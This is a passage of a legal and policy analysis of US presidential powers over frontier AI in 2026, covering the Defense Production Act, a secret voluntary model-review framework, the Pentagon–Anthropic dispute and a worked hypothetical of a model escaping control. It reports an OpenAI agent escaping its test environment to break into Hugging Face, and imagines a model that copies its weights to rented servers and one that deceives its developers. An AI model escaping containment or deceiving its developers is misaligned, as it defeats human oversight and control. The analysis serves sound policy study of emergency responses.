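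In January 2024 the White House announced that the Commerce Department had begun requiring reports. That September the department proposed a permanent rule that would have required companies to notify it every quarter of any covered training run they planned for the next six months. The department took public comments but had not issued a final rule when Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes the revocation.

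### Does a production law cover safety reports?

Writing for the Mercatus Center, a free-market research center, Mehra (2025) argues in *Executive Orders on AI* that Biden stretched the Defense Production Act beyond its text and history. Mehra points out that Congress wrote the act to increase production, build stockpiles and put urgent orders first. President Dwight Eisenhower used it to mine minerals, President Jimmy Carter to research synthetic fuels, and Trump to get ventilators made, but a demand for safety test results produces nothing. Mehra compares that demand with Trump's order to keep meat plants open during the pandemic and Biden's attempt to speed up baby formula production, both of which Mehra also considers unlawful.

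Mehra also complains that Biden was responding partly to speculative future threats and partly to problems, such as discrimination and job losses, that have little to do with national defense. The second complaint is less convincing, because those problems appear in the order's general statements of policy. The reporting section had the narrower aim of verifying "the continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI", including for national defense and critical infrastructure.

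That wording suggests the best reply to Mehra, which is that if the armed forces and power companies depend on a model, its failure is a supply problem, like a shortage of munitions, and safety tests can give warning of it. The act also lets the president collect information for studies of what American industry can do. Mehra accepts that Biden "plausibly derived" the disclosure requirements from this part of the act.

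No court ruled on the dispute. Biden probably had the better argument about a single survey, since Congress gave the president wide discretion over what to ask. His case for requiring developers to file quarterly reports indefinitely would have been weaker, because that looks more like regulating an industry than preparing to buy from it.

### What Trump signed

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new Mythos model had powerful hacking abilities, and the administration began to reconsider its opposition to AI rules. Trump canceled a signing planned for 21 May because he disliked the order's text. Newsday reported that he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. Press accounts suggest that officials first wanted 90 days with each model and settled for 30 to reassure the industry. Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, without a ceremony.

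In the Federal Register text of *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the president cites only "the Constitution and the laws of the United States of America" as his authority. The order mentions a few statutes, but only to define a term and to list crimes for prosecutors to pursue. A president can have his own officials design a test and invite companies to take it without a statute, but he would need one to make them take it.

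Section 3 of the order provides for a "voluntary framework" and specifies that nothing in the section authorizes a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for AI models. Officials therefore cannot use section 3 as a source of licensing power, but the disclaimer does not bar them from using other powers, and section 5 preserves whatever authority agencies have under other laws. Ten days after the order was issued, the Commerce Department used export law to restrict Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The restrictions were hard to reconcile with the order's cooperative tone but did not breach its text.

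The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Defense Department, decides which models count as "covered frontier models". The director must consult several other officials but does not need their agreement. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director both sets the standard and applies it, so nobody outside can catch mistakes. The decision has no legal effect by itself, and a company may lawfully release a covered model without showing it to anyone in government.

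The order's test covers only "advanced cyber capabilities", or how well a model can attack and defend computer systems. The Texas model imagined earlier, which deceives its developers, could fall below the threshold if it were mediocre at hacking. So could a model that was very good at designing pathogens. Biden's measure, the amount of computing used in training, is only a rough guide to what a model can do. But a developer could check whether a model met that threshold without asking the government, and outsiders could argue about whether the threshold was set correctly.

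The order lets the government have a model for up to 30 days before the developer gives it to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. News reports often inaccurately describe this period as a review before public release. The order does not define a trusted partner or limit how long those partners can have the model to themselves.

### The unpublished framework

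The officials named in the order had 60 days to design the framework. A White House official told Axios that they finished it on time, and staff went through it with companies on 4 August. Those at the meeting agreed to the arrangement, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). They could not scan or photograph the document, so they later had to rely largely on memory.

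What outsiders know of the contents comes from people who attended or heard about the meetings. Axios' sources, in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), described these terms:

- The framework covers only closed models, whose developers keep the weights to themselves. It does not restrict open models once their developers have released them.
- A covered model must be state of the art and pose national security risks, but neither phrase has a clear definition.
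- During the review, the developer would keep the model in a high-security environment, limit which employees could use it and log who did.
- Officials from several parts of the administration would conduct the review, with no single office in charge.

One source described the definition more bluntly in a later Axios *Scoop* (2026), saying the government in effect tells companies "you know what I mean". The final document also had no procedure for telling the public about incidents involving unreleased models. That omission became more awkward after an OpenAI agent hacked into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

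The order classifies the test for hacking ability but not the framework. Asked about this, the White House official said that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). In September a coalition of groups from left and right called for the framework to be published. In *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, Stan (2026) noted that the preview had mostly left out open-source developers. The review also left them out, so the secrecy probably matters most to a small company that has a strong closed model and wants to know whether the government will expect to see it.

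The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covers, who has seen it and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters to countries such as Britain, whose AI Security Institute tests American models. Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* adds that outsiders do not know when the 30-day period starts, what would justify extending it or what happens when it ends.

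### The GPT-5.6 launch

The release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 showed how a voluntary review could work. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, discussed the model with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on 24 June, twelve days after Lutnick's department issued its directive to Anthropic. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. Altman called this "bad news" and said the government had requested it. In a memo to staff, quoted in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), he wrote that this was "not our preferred long term model". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

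Conner argues in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that this amounts to licensing. He says the government now decides what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. He calls the program "voluntary" in name only, since every developer saw what happened to Anthropic. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the right, reaches nearly the same conclusion and says the order creates an involuntary preapproval regime.

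In July, CNBC reported that Anthropic and OpenAI would need explicit government approval for their lists of early partners, which the companies had previously chosen themselves. A White House official replied that the government does not "provide approvals for AI releases", according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*. That denial is hard to reconcile with the GPT-5.6 launch, unless the official meant only approvals required by law.

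But the launch is weaker evidence of coercion than Conner suggests. OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic withdrew its models, and one of its executives had told Politico that the company wanted mandatory evaluations. It may have been fairly willing to accept a short delay regardless of what happened to Anthropic. Its acceptance is a much weaker test of whether the program is voluntary than a refusal would have been.

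Jessica Ji, an analyst at the research center CSET, calls the arrangement a system of "soft compliance" in which a company has no room to decline once the White House decides that its model threatens national security. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026) reports her comments and also reports that five Democratic senators asked the White House for its evaluation standards and the basis for the restrictions on Anthropic.

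### Who gains from discretion

In the Just Security essay *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, Heath argues that the order fits a wider pattern in which Trump prefers to govern through broad discretion and private deals, which let him bypass ordinary rulemaking and, as far as possible, the courts. A "chokepoint" is something that many people need and a few can control, such as access to the best AI models. Whoever controls it can reward allies and punish enemies without passing any rule.

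On this account, the companies are partly victims, but a leading lab that becomes the government's partner also gains some protection from rivals. The order has officials design the framework "with AI developers" and mentions no other group. One law firm quickly advised companies to approach the agencies and position themselves to become trusted partners. Heath sees that advice as a sign of a patronage system.

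Conner says a president could abuse such a system by, for example, naming the Republican National Committee a trusted partner shortly before an election and leaving out the Democratic National Committee. There is no evidence that anything like this has happened, but outsiders would struggle to find out if it did because the criteria and the list of partners are unpublished.

Heath wrote in June, before the framework existed, and later events support only part of the argument. "Trusted partner" still has no public definition, and the rules have indeed developed in private. Most alarmingly, Heath suggested that the government and a lab might keep a model within a small circle indefinitely, but GPT-5.6 was restricted for less than two weeks, and the exclusion of open models limits how far the government could control the market. Heath also acknowledged that the order might have no effect.

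### The administration's case

The White House presents the order as a partnership. Its fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, contrasts this with Biden's "top-down" approach and promises that officials will not pick winners and losers. In September, Vice President JD Vance also argued for working with companies instead of regulating them, according to Robles (2026) in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. The promise not to pick winners and losers is hard to keep when the government helps choose which companies get a powerful model first.

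The case for speed is stronger. The administration had a framework about four months after the Mythos announcement, whereas Biden's Commerce Department had not finished its rule nearly 15 months after his order, long enough for a company to release several generations of models. The department collected reports while it worked on the rule, but these were a poor substitute for testing the models.

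Some secrecy is also reasonable. If the NSA published its hacking test, developers could train their models to do badly on it, and criminals could learn which attacks worry the government most. That is a good reason to hide the questions and perhaps the passing score, but not to hide how long a review can last or how a company can dispute the result.

Developers can choose not to take part, and this is the weakness the administration has most trouble answering. The Congressional Research Service warns of gaps if major companies decline, if the criteria are too narrow, or if 30 days is too short to find the dangers. It adds that gathering sensitive details about many models in federal computer systems could attract hackers.

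Trump has nonetheless continued to rely on cooperation. On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a joint commitment to independent audits and stronger internal controls. Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the commitment had no means of enforcement. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing".

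### Control without a finding

Ordering an American company to stop serving a model to Americans is among the hardest actions for a president to justify under existing statutes in an AI emergency. In June 2026, OpenAI agreed to a temporary version of such a restriction at the government's request.

Someone in the administration presumably judged GPT-5.6 risky enough to hold back. In practice that judgment resembled an emergency finding, but no official had to sign it, publish it or give reasons. If Trump had declared a national emergency to restrict the model, he would have had to name a statute and follow the NEA's rules on notice, renewal and votes in Congress. A request requires none of this, so a president who can get what he wants by asking has good reason not to declare an emergency.

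A request is also hard to challenge in court because the company has agreed to it, and customers who have to wait may have no order to sue over. Under Section 5, Trump's order creates no rights enforceable against the government. A company that felt threatened might rely on *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), in which the Supreme Court held that officials may not coerce private companies to suppress views the officials dislike. But that ruling would help little if the officials were worried about hacking rather than opinions, and a lab that needs government goodwill for its next release has a strong reason not to sue.

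This kind of control has serious limits in a real emergency. It works only if the developer is still able and willing to switch its model off, and it gives the government no power over a Chinese lab. In August, officials encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to public release, but the OpenAI agent that broke into Hugging Face was running on unreleased models. A model might escape at that stage before the government has tested it.

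## The Pentagon's 2026 threat to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic

Four months before OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 at the government's request, Anthropic refused the Pentagon's request for fewer limits on its use of Claude, Anthropic's model. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act to remove those limits, but he never issued an order under the act. Instead, the administration labeled Anthropic a security risk and told federal agencies to stop using its products. Anthropic has been fighting those measures in court since March 2026.

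### The two uses Anthropic refused

American intelligence and defense agencies began using Claude in 2024. The Pentagon and Anthropic agree on most of the facts in Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. According to the order, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms of use for the government were looser than those for ordinary customers and allowed, for example, offensive cyber operations. But they had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare", in which weapons choose and attack targets on their own.

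In fall 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to replace all of its restrictions with a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth extended the demand to every Pentagon contract for AI, ordering officials to add "any lawful use" language.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained the refusals in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Amodei wrote that Claude could not yet conduct autonomous warfare reliably, and that a mistake could be grave. He also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. If he is right, a promise to use Claude lawfully would not protect Americans from such surveillance. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

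The Pentagon mainly argued that elected leaders and their appointees should decide which lawful operations go ahead, and that a contractor should not have a veto. Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the military would have to call the company in real time for an exception to its limits. That arrangement would be hard to justify in the middle of a battle. He was also alarmed that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), press reports identified the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use.

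Neither position had to lead to a legal fight. Anthropic was free to refuse the work, and the Pentagon was free to buy from someone else, as Judge Lin acknowledged.

### From an ultimatum to a ban

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to an Anthropic executive's account, which the government did not dispute, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to allow all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and other agencies. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to declare Anthropic essential to national security and make it provide Claude without the company's restrictions.

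Amodei publicly refused on 26 February, saying the company "cannot in good conscience" agree. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, President Donald Trump announced on social media that every federal agency must immediately stop using Anthropic's technology, though the Pentagon and some others would have six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was ordering the designation and that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

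Neither post named a statute. The Pentagon gave its justification afterward, in a four-page memorandum that Michael dated 2 March, and Hegseth signed the formal determination the next day. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received the letter, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract, writing "we are very close here".

In their posts, Hegseth also declared that Anthropic would keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months, and Trump threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if it was unhelpful during that time. An order under the Defense Production Act might have given them a legal basis for compelling the company's help, but they did not issue one. Since Amodei had already offered to help with a transition, nobody tested whether the government could have forced him to.

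### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws. On 9 March the company challenged one designation in San Francisco and the other in the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., the only court that can review decisions under the second law.

| | Section 3252 of title 10 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Judge Lin, San Francisco | D.C. Circuit |
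| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What conduct counts | Covert acts such as sabotage | Manipulating a product so as to deny its function, whatever the motive |
| Free speech | The government punished Anthropic for its criticism | The Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term |
| Notice | Anthropic should have had it beforehand | The need for speed justified giving it afterward |
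| Result | Struck down, 27 August 2026 | Upheld by 2 to 1, 25 September 2026 |

Judge Lin provisionally blocked the government's measures on 26 March. Her August ruling covered the designation and also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, as Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported. The government's lawyers had conceded that no statute let Hegseth bar contractors from all business with Anthropic.

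Michael had warned in his memorandum that Anthropic could disable Claude during a military operation. The company submitted evidence that it cannot see, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon is running it, and the government dropped the claim. Its remaining argument was that it could no longer trust Anthropic, partly because of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Judge Lin concluded that officials wanted to make an example of a critic.

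The D.C. Circuit was more deferential from the start. In April it refused to suspend the designation while it heard the case, weighing one company's financial losses against judicial interference in "an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In September, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the 2018 law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". He accepted that the company may have noble intentions, but reasoned that it shapes Claude's behavior each time it trains a new version and that the Pentagon could not be expected to use old versions forever.

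The point about future models is fair, but it applies to any company that trains them. The government conceded in San Francisco that Claude was no riskier than other AI models whose workings are opaque. The Pentagon also tests each new version and decides whether to deploy it. Anthropic differed in having refused a contract term. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson argued in dissent that the law does not cover "honest and upfront enforcement" of such limits, and warned that the next supplier would have to accept the defense secretary's demands or risk the same label.

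Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports Trump's agenda, objected that Judge Lin's ruling neglected the uncertainty a commander faces when a supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses" (Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*). That uncertainty would have justified the Pentagon in changing suppliers, but it does not explain why housing regulators also had to stop using Claude.

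On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. In its petition, Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). A bipartisan group of 17 former officials supported the request, warning of a threat to "all defense contractors" (Vincent, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight*, 2026).

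The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably agree, because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. The two sides have not announced a settlement, and for now the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems. Anthropic might not regain its military business even if it wins, because officials were preparing in September to move all classified work off its models by October, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026).

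### Serving the Pentagon first

No court has considered what Hegseth could have ordered under the Defense Production Act. The fullest analysis came from Alan Rozenshtein, a University of Minnesota law professor who later filed a brief supporting Anthropic. In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* (2026), he argues that the government's authority under the act depends on what it demands. He assumes that Hegseth meant Title I, which covers priority orders and allocations.

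The easiest demand to justify is for faster access to the existing product. Title I lets the government require that its contracts "take priority over performance under any other contract", which would have put the Pentagon's requests to Claude ahead of those from Anthropic's other customers. The government regularly buys software and computing services this way, and Rozenshtein considers its authority to do so well established.

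But the Pentagon already had access to Claude and was unhappy with the terms. Under Commerce Department regulations, a company can reject a priority order if the buyer will not meet its "regularly established terms of sale or payment", unless Commerce directs otherwise. Anthropic could have argued that every customer accepts limits on use, and that the Pentagon's were already looser than most.

### Dropping the contractual limits

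Hegseth most likely wanted Claude unchanged except for the removal of the two contractual restrictions. He could have relied on the words "upon such conditions" in the allocation power to get this. Title I also lets the president "require acceptance and performance" of contracts by any company he finds able to fill them. Government lawyers would have argued that the Pentagon was asking for the same model under a different contract.

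Anthropic would have replied that the limits are part of the service and that it doesn't sell Claude to anyone without them. On that view, the Pentagon was demanding a new product. The regulations normally let a company reject an order for "an item not supplied or for a service not performed", although here too the Commerce Department can direct otherwise.

Some agencies, including the Department of Homeland Security, have taken the view that the act can force a company to make something new. James Baker, a former chief judge of the military's highest appeals court, thinks Congress would have needed to authorize that clearly. He has also found that presidents have barely used the act's allocation power since the Korean War, when the government used it to ration metals such as aluminum and copper.

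Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation power arguably favors the government, though he agrees with the analyst Charlie Bullock that neither side has a sure case. Evidence that later came out in San Francisco makes the government's argument somewhat stronger. Anthropic showed that its limits on the Pentagon were contractual and that it had no technical way to enforce them, which helped it rebut the claim that it could sabotage an operation. In a case under the Defense Production Act, the same evidence would suggest that the Pentagon already had the product it wanted and needed only permission to use it.

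A free-speech defense would be difficult. Removing a clause from a contract does not obviously make Anthropic express anything. Judge Lin held that the company's public explanation of its limits was protected speech. But an order that only changed the terms, without the insults in Trump's and Hegseth's posts, would be harder to portray as punishment for speaking.

### Retraining the model

New contract terms might not have been enough, because Anthropic also trains Claude to behave in certain ways. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the ordinary commercial version refused some of its prompts, and Anthropic had to help fix this. Even if the Pentagon had won the right to use Claude for autonomous weapons, the model might have refused some requests, and the Pentagon could then have demanded a retrained version.

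The textual basis for that demand is the act's definition of "services", which includes the development of a critical technology item. Government lawyers could argue that retraining Claude is such a service.

A retrained model looks much more like a new product than the same model under a new contract does. The objection that Congress never clearly authorized the order is therefore stronger against an order to retrain than against one that only changes contract terms, and the major questions doctrine would strengthen it further.

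Rozenshtein compares this demand to the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software that would unlock iPhones. In one of those cases, a magistrate judge in New York refused the government's request because it asked the court to grant a power that Congress had withheld. But the FBI relied on a general law about court orders, whereas the Defense Production Act expressly lets the government compel companies to act, so the Pentagon would begin with a stronger legal argument.

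Forced retraining also raises the most serious free-speech objection, which is compelled speech. The First Amendment generally prevents the government from making people express views they reject. If a company's decisions about how to train a model are editorial, like a newspaper's decisions about what to print, then forcing Anthropic to remove Claude's objections to mass surveillance would make the company express values it opposes. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court recognized that some algorithms for selecting content are protected expression, but several justices doubted how far that principle goes.

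The government could argue that a model picking out targets on a classified network performs a task and publishes nothing. That would be a good argument for a narrow military tool, but a weaker one if the order changed how Claude discusses surveillance or war with the public. Courts have not settled the question.

Hegseth might not have needed to win any of these arguments. A company that defies an order under the act faces criminal penalties, so Bullock expected Anthropic to comply under protest and ask a judge to block the order within days. Rozenshtein pointed out that the threat only had to be credible enough to change the company's behavior. By then, other leading AI companies had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work, and xAI had also accepted them for classified work. Anthropic still refused, which suggests that the legal uncertainty did not make the threat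 as effective as it might have.

### A security risk that the military needed

Critics noted that Hegseth's two threats seemed contradictory. Rozenshtein found it difficult to see how Anthropic could be a supply chain risk and also so essential that the government had to compel access to its technology. Judge Lin treated the Defense Production Act threat as evidence that officials did not really fear sabotage. She noted that officials were also discussing uses for Anthropic's newer Mythos model, which the National Security Agency had reportedly begun to deploy.

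The best explanation is that both threats addressed the same problem. The Pentagon relied on Claude, but Anthropic wanted a say in how the military used it. The more useful the model became, the more harm a sudden refusal could do. Hegseth could solve this by removing Anthropic's limits or by no longer using Claude. Similarly, a hospital that considers a drug vital but its only manufacturer unreliable might try to secure the supply before looking for a substitute. The D.C. Circuit's reading of the 2018 law fits this explanation because it allows the Pentagon to treat a supplier as a risk without treating it as an enemy.

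This explains the choice Hegseth offered on 24 February fairly well, but not the government's later claim that Anthropic might secretly alter a model regardless of what its contract said. If officials believed that, an order under the Defense Production Act would have forced them to depend on a company they thought might sabotage its models. An order to retrain Claude would have been even stranger, because the same company would have built the new version.

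### Pressure to remove safeguards

President Joe Biden had used the Defense Production Act to collect information from AI developers. Hegseth's threat is the closest the government is publicly known to have come to using the act's stronger Title I powers against a frontier lab. He wanted to loosen the limits Anthropic had placed on its model.

Anthropic was more cautious than the government about autonomous weapons and surveillance, whereas people who discuss an AI emergency often picture a cautious government restraining a reckless company. Title I is also better suited to Hegseth's demand than to a shutdown. In a real emergency, a president might use it to get a lab's most capable model for defense against an escaped AI system, and order the lab to drop restrictions that would slow the work down. Dropping them could be sensible, but it could also remove a safeguard just when it was needed.

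Hegseth could have carried out his threat without a declared emergency. Under the DPA Modernization Act, a pending House bill, Trump would probably have had to declare one, but he could have used Anthropic's refusal as the grounds.

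## A worked example: what a president could order if an AI system escaped control

In September 2026, President Donald Trump argued that the Defense Production Act and existing national security laws already let the government rein in dangerous AI. Experts warned that nobody had tested these laws against a frontier model (Phillips, 2026, *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency*). Trump had posted a few days earlier that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", according to AP's *What President Trump says is enough to contain rogue AI* (2026). A detailed example helps show how much a president could lawfully do.

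Suppose that on Monday, 1 March 2027, an American lab tells the White House that it has lost control of a frontier model. During a test, the model copied its weights to rented servers. Two American cloud companies own some of the servers, and a foreign company owns the rest, which are abroad. As far as anyone knows, the model has not damaged anything. The lab is also training a more capable model at its data center in Texas and expects to finish in five weeks. Its engineers do not know why the first model escaped, so they can't promise the second one won't. The chief executive wants to keep training anyway, partly because rivals are close behind and partly in the hope that the new model will help catch the old one.

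In this example, an AI system has taken over computers on its own and can't be shut down. This goes a step beyond the incident of July 2026, when an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face. Giella reported that Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates has dismissed talk of kill switches on the grounds that AI systems do not yet "autonomously grab computers and can't be shut down".

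In this example, the president declares a national emergency the same day and names every statute he might need. Congress has also renewed the temporary parts of the Defense Production Act, which were due to expire in December 2026. Without that renewal, the president loses the main legal basis for three of the eight orders below, those for test results, weights and chips.

### Hand over the test results

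The president would first need information, which section 705 of the Defense Production Act lets him demand once he finds that he needs it to administer the act. Officials could send the demand within hours. The usual objection, that safety data has little to do with production, would be weaker here because officials would need the data to decide what defensive work to order.

The same power covers the cloud companies, whose records might be more useful than the lab's. A list of new customers who had suddenly rented a lot of computing power would be a good place to start looking for copies.

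Trump's June 2026 order offers a voluntary alternative (Cameron, 2026, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*), but it suits a finished model better than one still in training.

### Stop the training run

The president might most want to order a lab to stop training a model, but that order has the least legal support. No federal statute clearly lets him stop an American company from training a model on its own computers. IEEPA requires a foreign interest in the property, and the Defense Production Act lets him prioritize orders and allocate resources. If he signed a stop order anyway, the lab's lawyers would question its legal basis.

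The AI Kill Switch Act, which Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced in the House in July 2026, would fill part of this gap. It would let the Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, order a slowdown or shutdown of an AI system that can cause catastrophic harm, according to Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026).

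Even that bill might not cover the training run. It would let the department intervene in a "loss-of-control scenario", which *AI 'kill switch' bill floated by US House lawmakers* (Rozen, 2026) describes as one where a model has carried out a risky action its developer did not intend. The escaped model easily fits that definition, but the model in training has not done anything yet, so the government would have to argue that the two models are similar enough to treat as one danger.

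### Take custody of the weights

Officials might want a copy of the weights to study, or they might want the only copy so that the lab cannot use the model.

The president could try to get a copy of the system's weights for study by issuing a priority order under Title I of the Defense Production Act, after finding that the order would promote the national defense. The lab could object that it does not supply its weights to customers, an argument Anthropic might have made in its dispute with the Pentagon. If the lab cooperated, the government could have a copy within days.

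Holding the only copy of the weights would be a seizure, which is much harder to justify. The original Defense Production Act let the president requisition property, but Congress allowed that power to lapse in 1953. IEEPA allows confiscation only of foreign property, and only during armed hostilities or after a foreign attack. The Selective Service Act of 1948 still lets the government take over a plant whose owner refuses a compulsory order to supply the military. But the lab would have to refuse such an order first, and it is unclear whether weights count as the "articles or materials" the law covers.

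*Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) argues that Washington must treat the security of frontier labs as a national security responsibility rather than a private business decision. That is a reasonable view of who should protect the weights, but the president would still need legal authority to take them. Taking them would also not stop copies that had already escaped.

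### Cut off foreign users

The president could use IEEPA to order the lab to stop serving foreign customers, and the order could take effect the same day. He would have to find that there is an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes at least substantially from abroad. Copies of the model running on foreign servers make that finding easier to defend than if the model were running only in Texas.

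The lab would probably argue that the threat began in its own building. It could also argue that the answers its models give to foreigners are information, which IEEPA exempts. The first argument would have a better chance, though a court might well defer to the president on both.

The order would do little, because the escaped model has its own weights and does not need an account with the lab. It would help mainly if officials suspected that people abroad were using the lab's other models to assist the escaped one.

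### Stop cloud rental to foreign persons

An order to American cloud companies would be more useful, because the escaped model needs somewhere to run. One template is the grid emergency of August 2026, which lets the energy secretary ban risky foreign deals (Willrich, 2026, *White House Releases Executive Order Declaring a National Emergency*). A president could give the commerce secretary a similar power over cloud rentals, using the same IEEPA finding as for foreign users.

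Cloud companies could lock out a named foreign customer within hours. A general ban would take longer, because they would need rules for checking which customers are foreign. The most likely objection is that a general ban would punish thousands of businesses that have no connection to the escape.

IEEPA might also not reach the servers an escaped AI system was using. The statute covers property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest, and an AI system is neither. If the system had rented the servers in the name of an American whose identity it had stolen, there might be no foreigner involved. The president could still ask the cloud company to close the account, and the company would presumably agree because the account was fraudulent.

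The servers abroad are harder to deal with. The president could threaten to freeze the foreign company's American assets, but asking the host country's government for help would probably be faster.

### Direct chips to defensive work

Under Title I, officials could place priority orders with cloud companies for computing power to search networks for copies of the model and repair the weaknesses it might exploit. Protecting critical infrastructure counts as national defense, so officials could easily make the required finding. Work could begin within a day or two. The act protects the cloud companies from claims by customers whose orders were pushed back.

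The president could choose the chips the lab is using for its training run. That would pause the run without an order to stop training, and it could make sense if the cluster were unusually large and the lab's engineers knew best how to find the escaped model. But if suitable chips were idle nearby, a judge might suspect that the defensive work was a pretext for pausing the run. The lab would keep its partly trained model and could resume training when the government returned the cluster, though its rivals could keep training in the meantime.

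### Shut down data centers or network links

To cut the escaped model off from the internet, a president would use section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 (47 U.S.C. § 606, "War powers of President"). The section sets much looser conditions for radio than for wire.

Before using his emergency powers over radio, the president must proclaim a war, a threat of war, or "a state of public peril or disaster or other national emergency". An AI emergency would qualify. If he thinks it necessary for national security or defense, he can suspend the federal rules for radio stations, close the stations, remove their equipment or hand the stations to a government department. FEMA's *Section 706 of 47 U.S.C. 606, Priority Communications* describes the section as covering radio, television and cellular providers, so the president could probably shut down cell towers.

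The president can use the section's powers over wire communications only after proclaiming "a state or threat of war involving the United States". Other national emergencies are not enough. These powers are much like those over radio, but they end no later than six months after the war or threat does. The section also lets Congress end them sooner by concurrent resolution, but that provision has probably had no legal force since *INS v. Chadha*. JURIST's *No Congressional Approval Needed* (2025) lists the powers over radio and wire together, as if a national emergency were enough for both, which makes the section sound broader than it is.

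The difference matters because data centers mostly communicate through fiber-optic cables, which the Communications Act treats as wire. The radio provision also covers any "device capable of emitting electromagnetic radiations" within a wide range of frequencies, but only if the device is suitable as a navigational aid from more than five miles away, because Congress was thinking of signals that could guide an enemy. A government lawyer might point out that every server gives off some radio noise, but that alone would not meet the navigational requirement.

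Congress added the wire power in January 1942, seven weeks after Pearl Harbor. According to a congressional committee report, the president had controlled both wire and radio systems in the First World War under a law no longer in force. The new bill would apply in "time of war or threat of war".

An escaped AI system is not a country, so the president would struggle to call its escape a war. He would have a better case if a foreign government had released the model or was directing it. He might also rely on an unrelated war, such as the one the United States fought with Iran in 2026. Bloomberg's *Trump Taps Defense Act to Boost Stockpiles Worn by Iran War* (2026) described the strain of that war on US weapons stocks. Section 606 requires a state or threat of war, and a closure that serves national security and defense, but it does not expressly require the closure to relate to the war. The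 wording would therefore let a president proclaim a threat of war with Iran and close a cable in Texas, though a judge would probably find that reading hard to accept.

Once the president had issued the proclamation, a closure could begin within minutes. Presidents have delegated these powers to the White House science adviser, who could give the order. A company that willfully disobeyed would face a fine of only $5,000, though its executives could go to prison for a year. The section entitles owners to compensation if the government uses their equipment, but does not clearly entitle them to any if the government only closes a facility.

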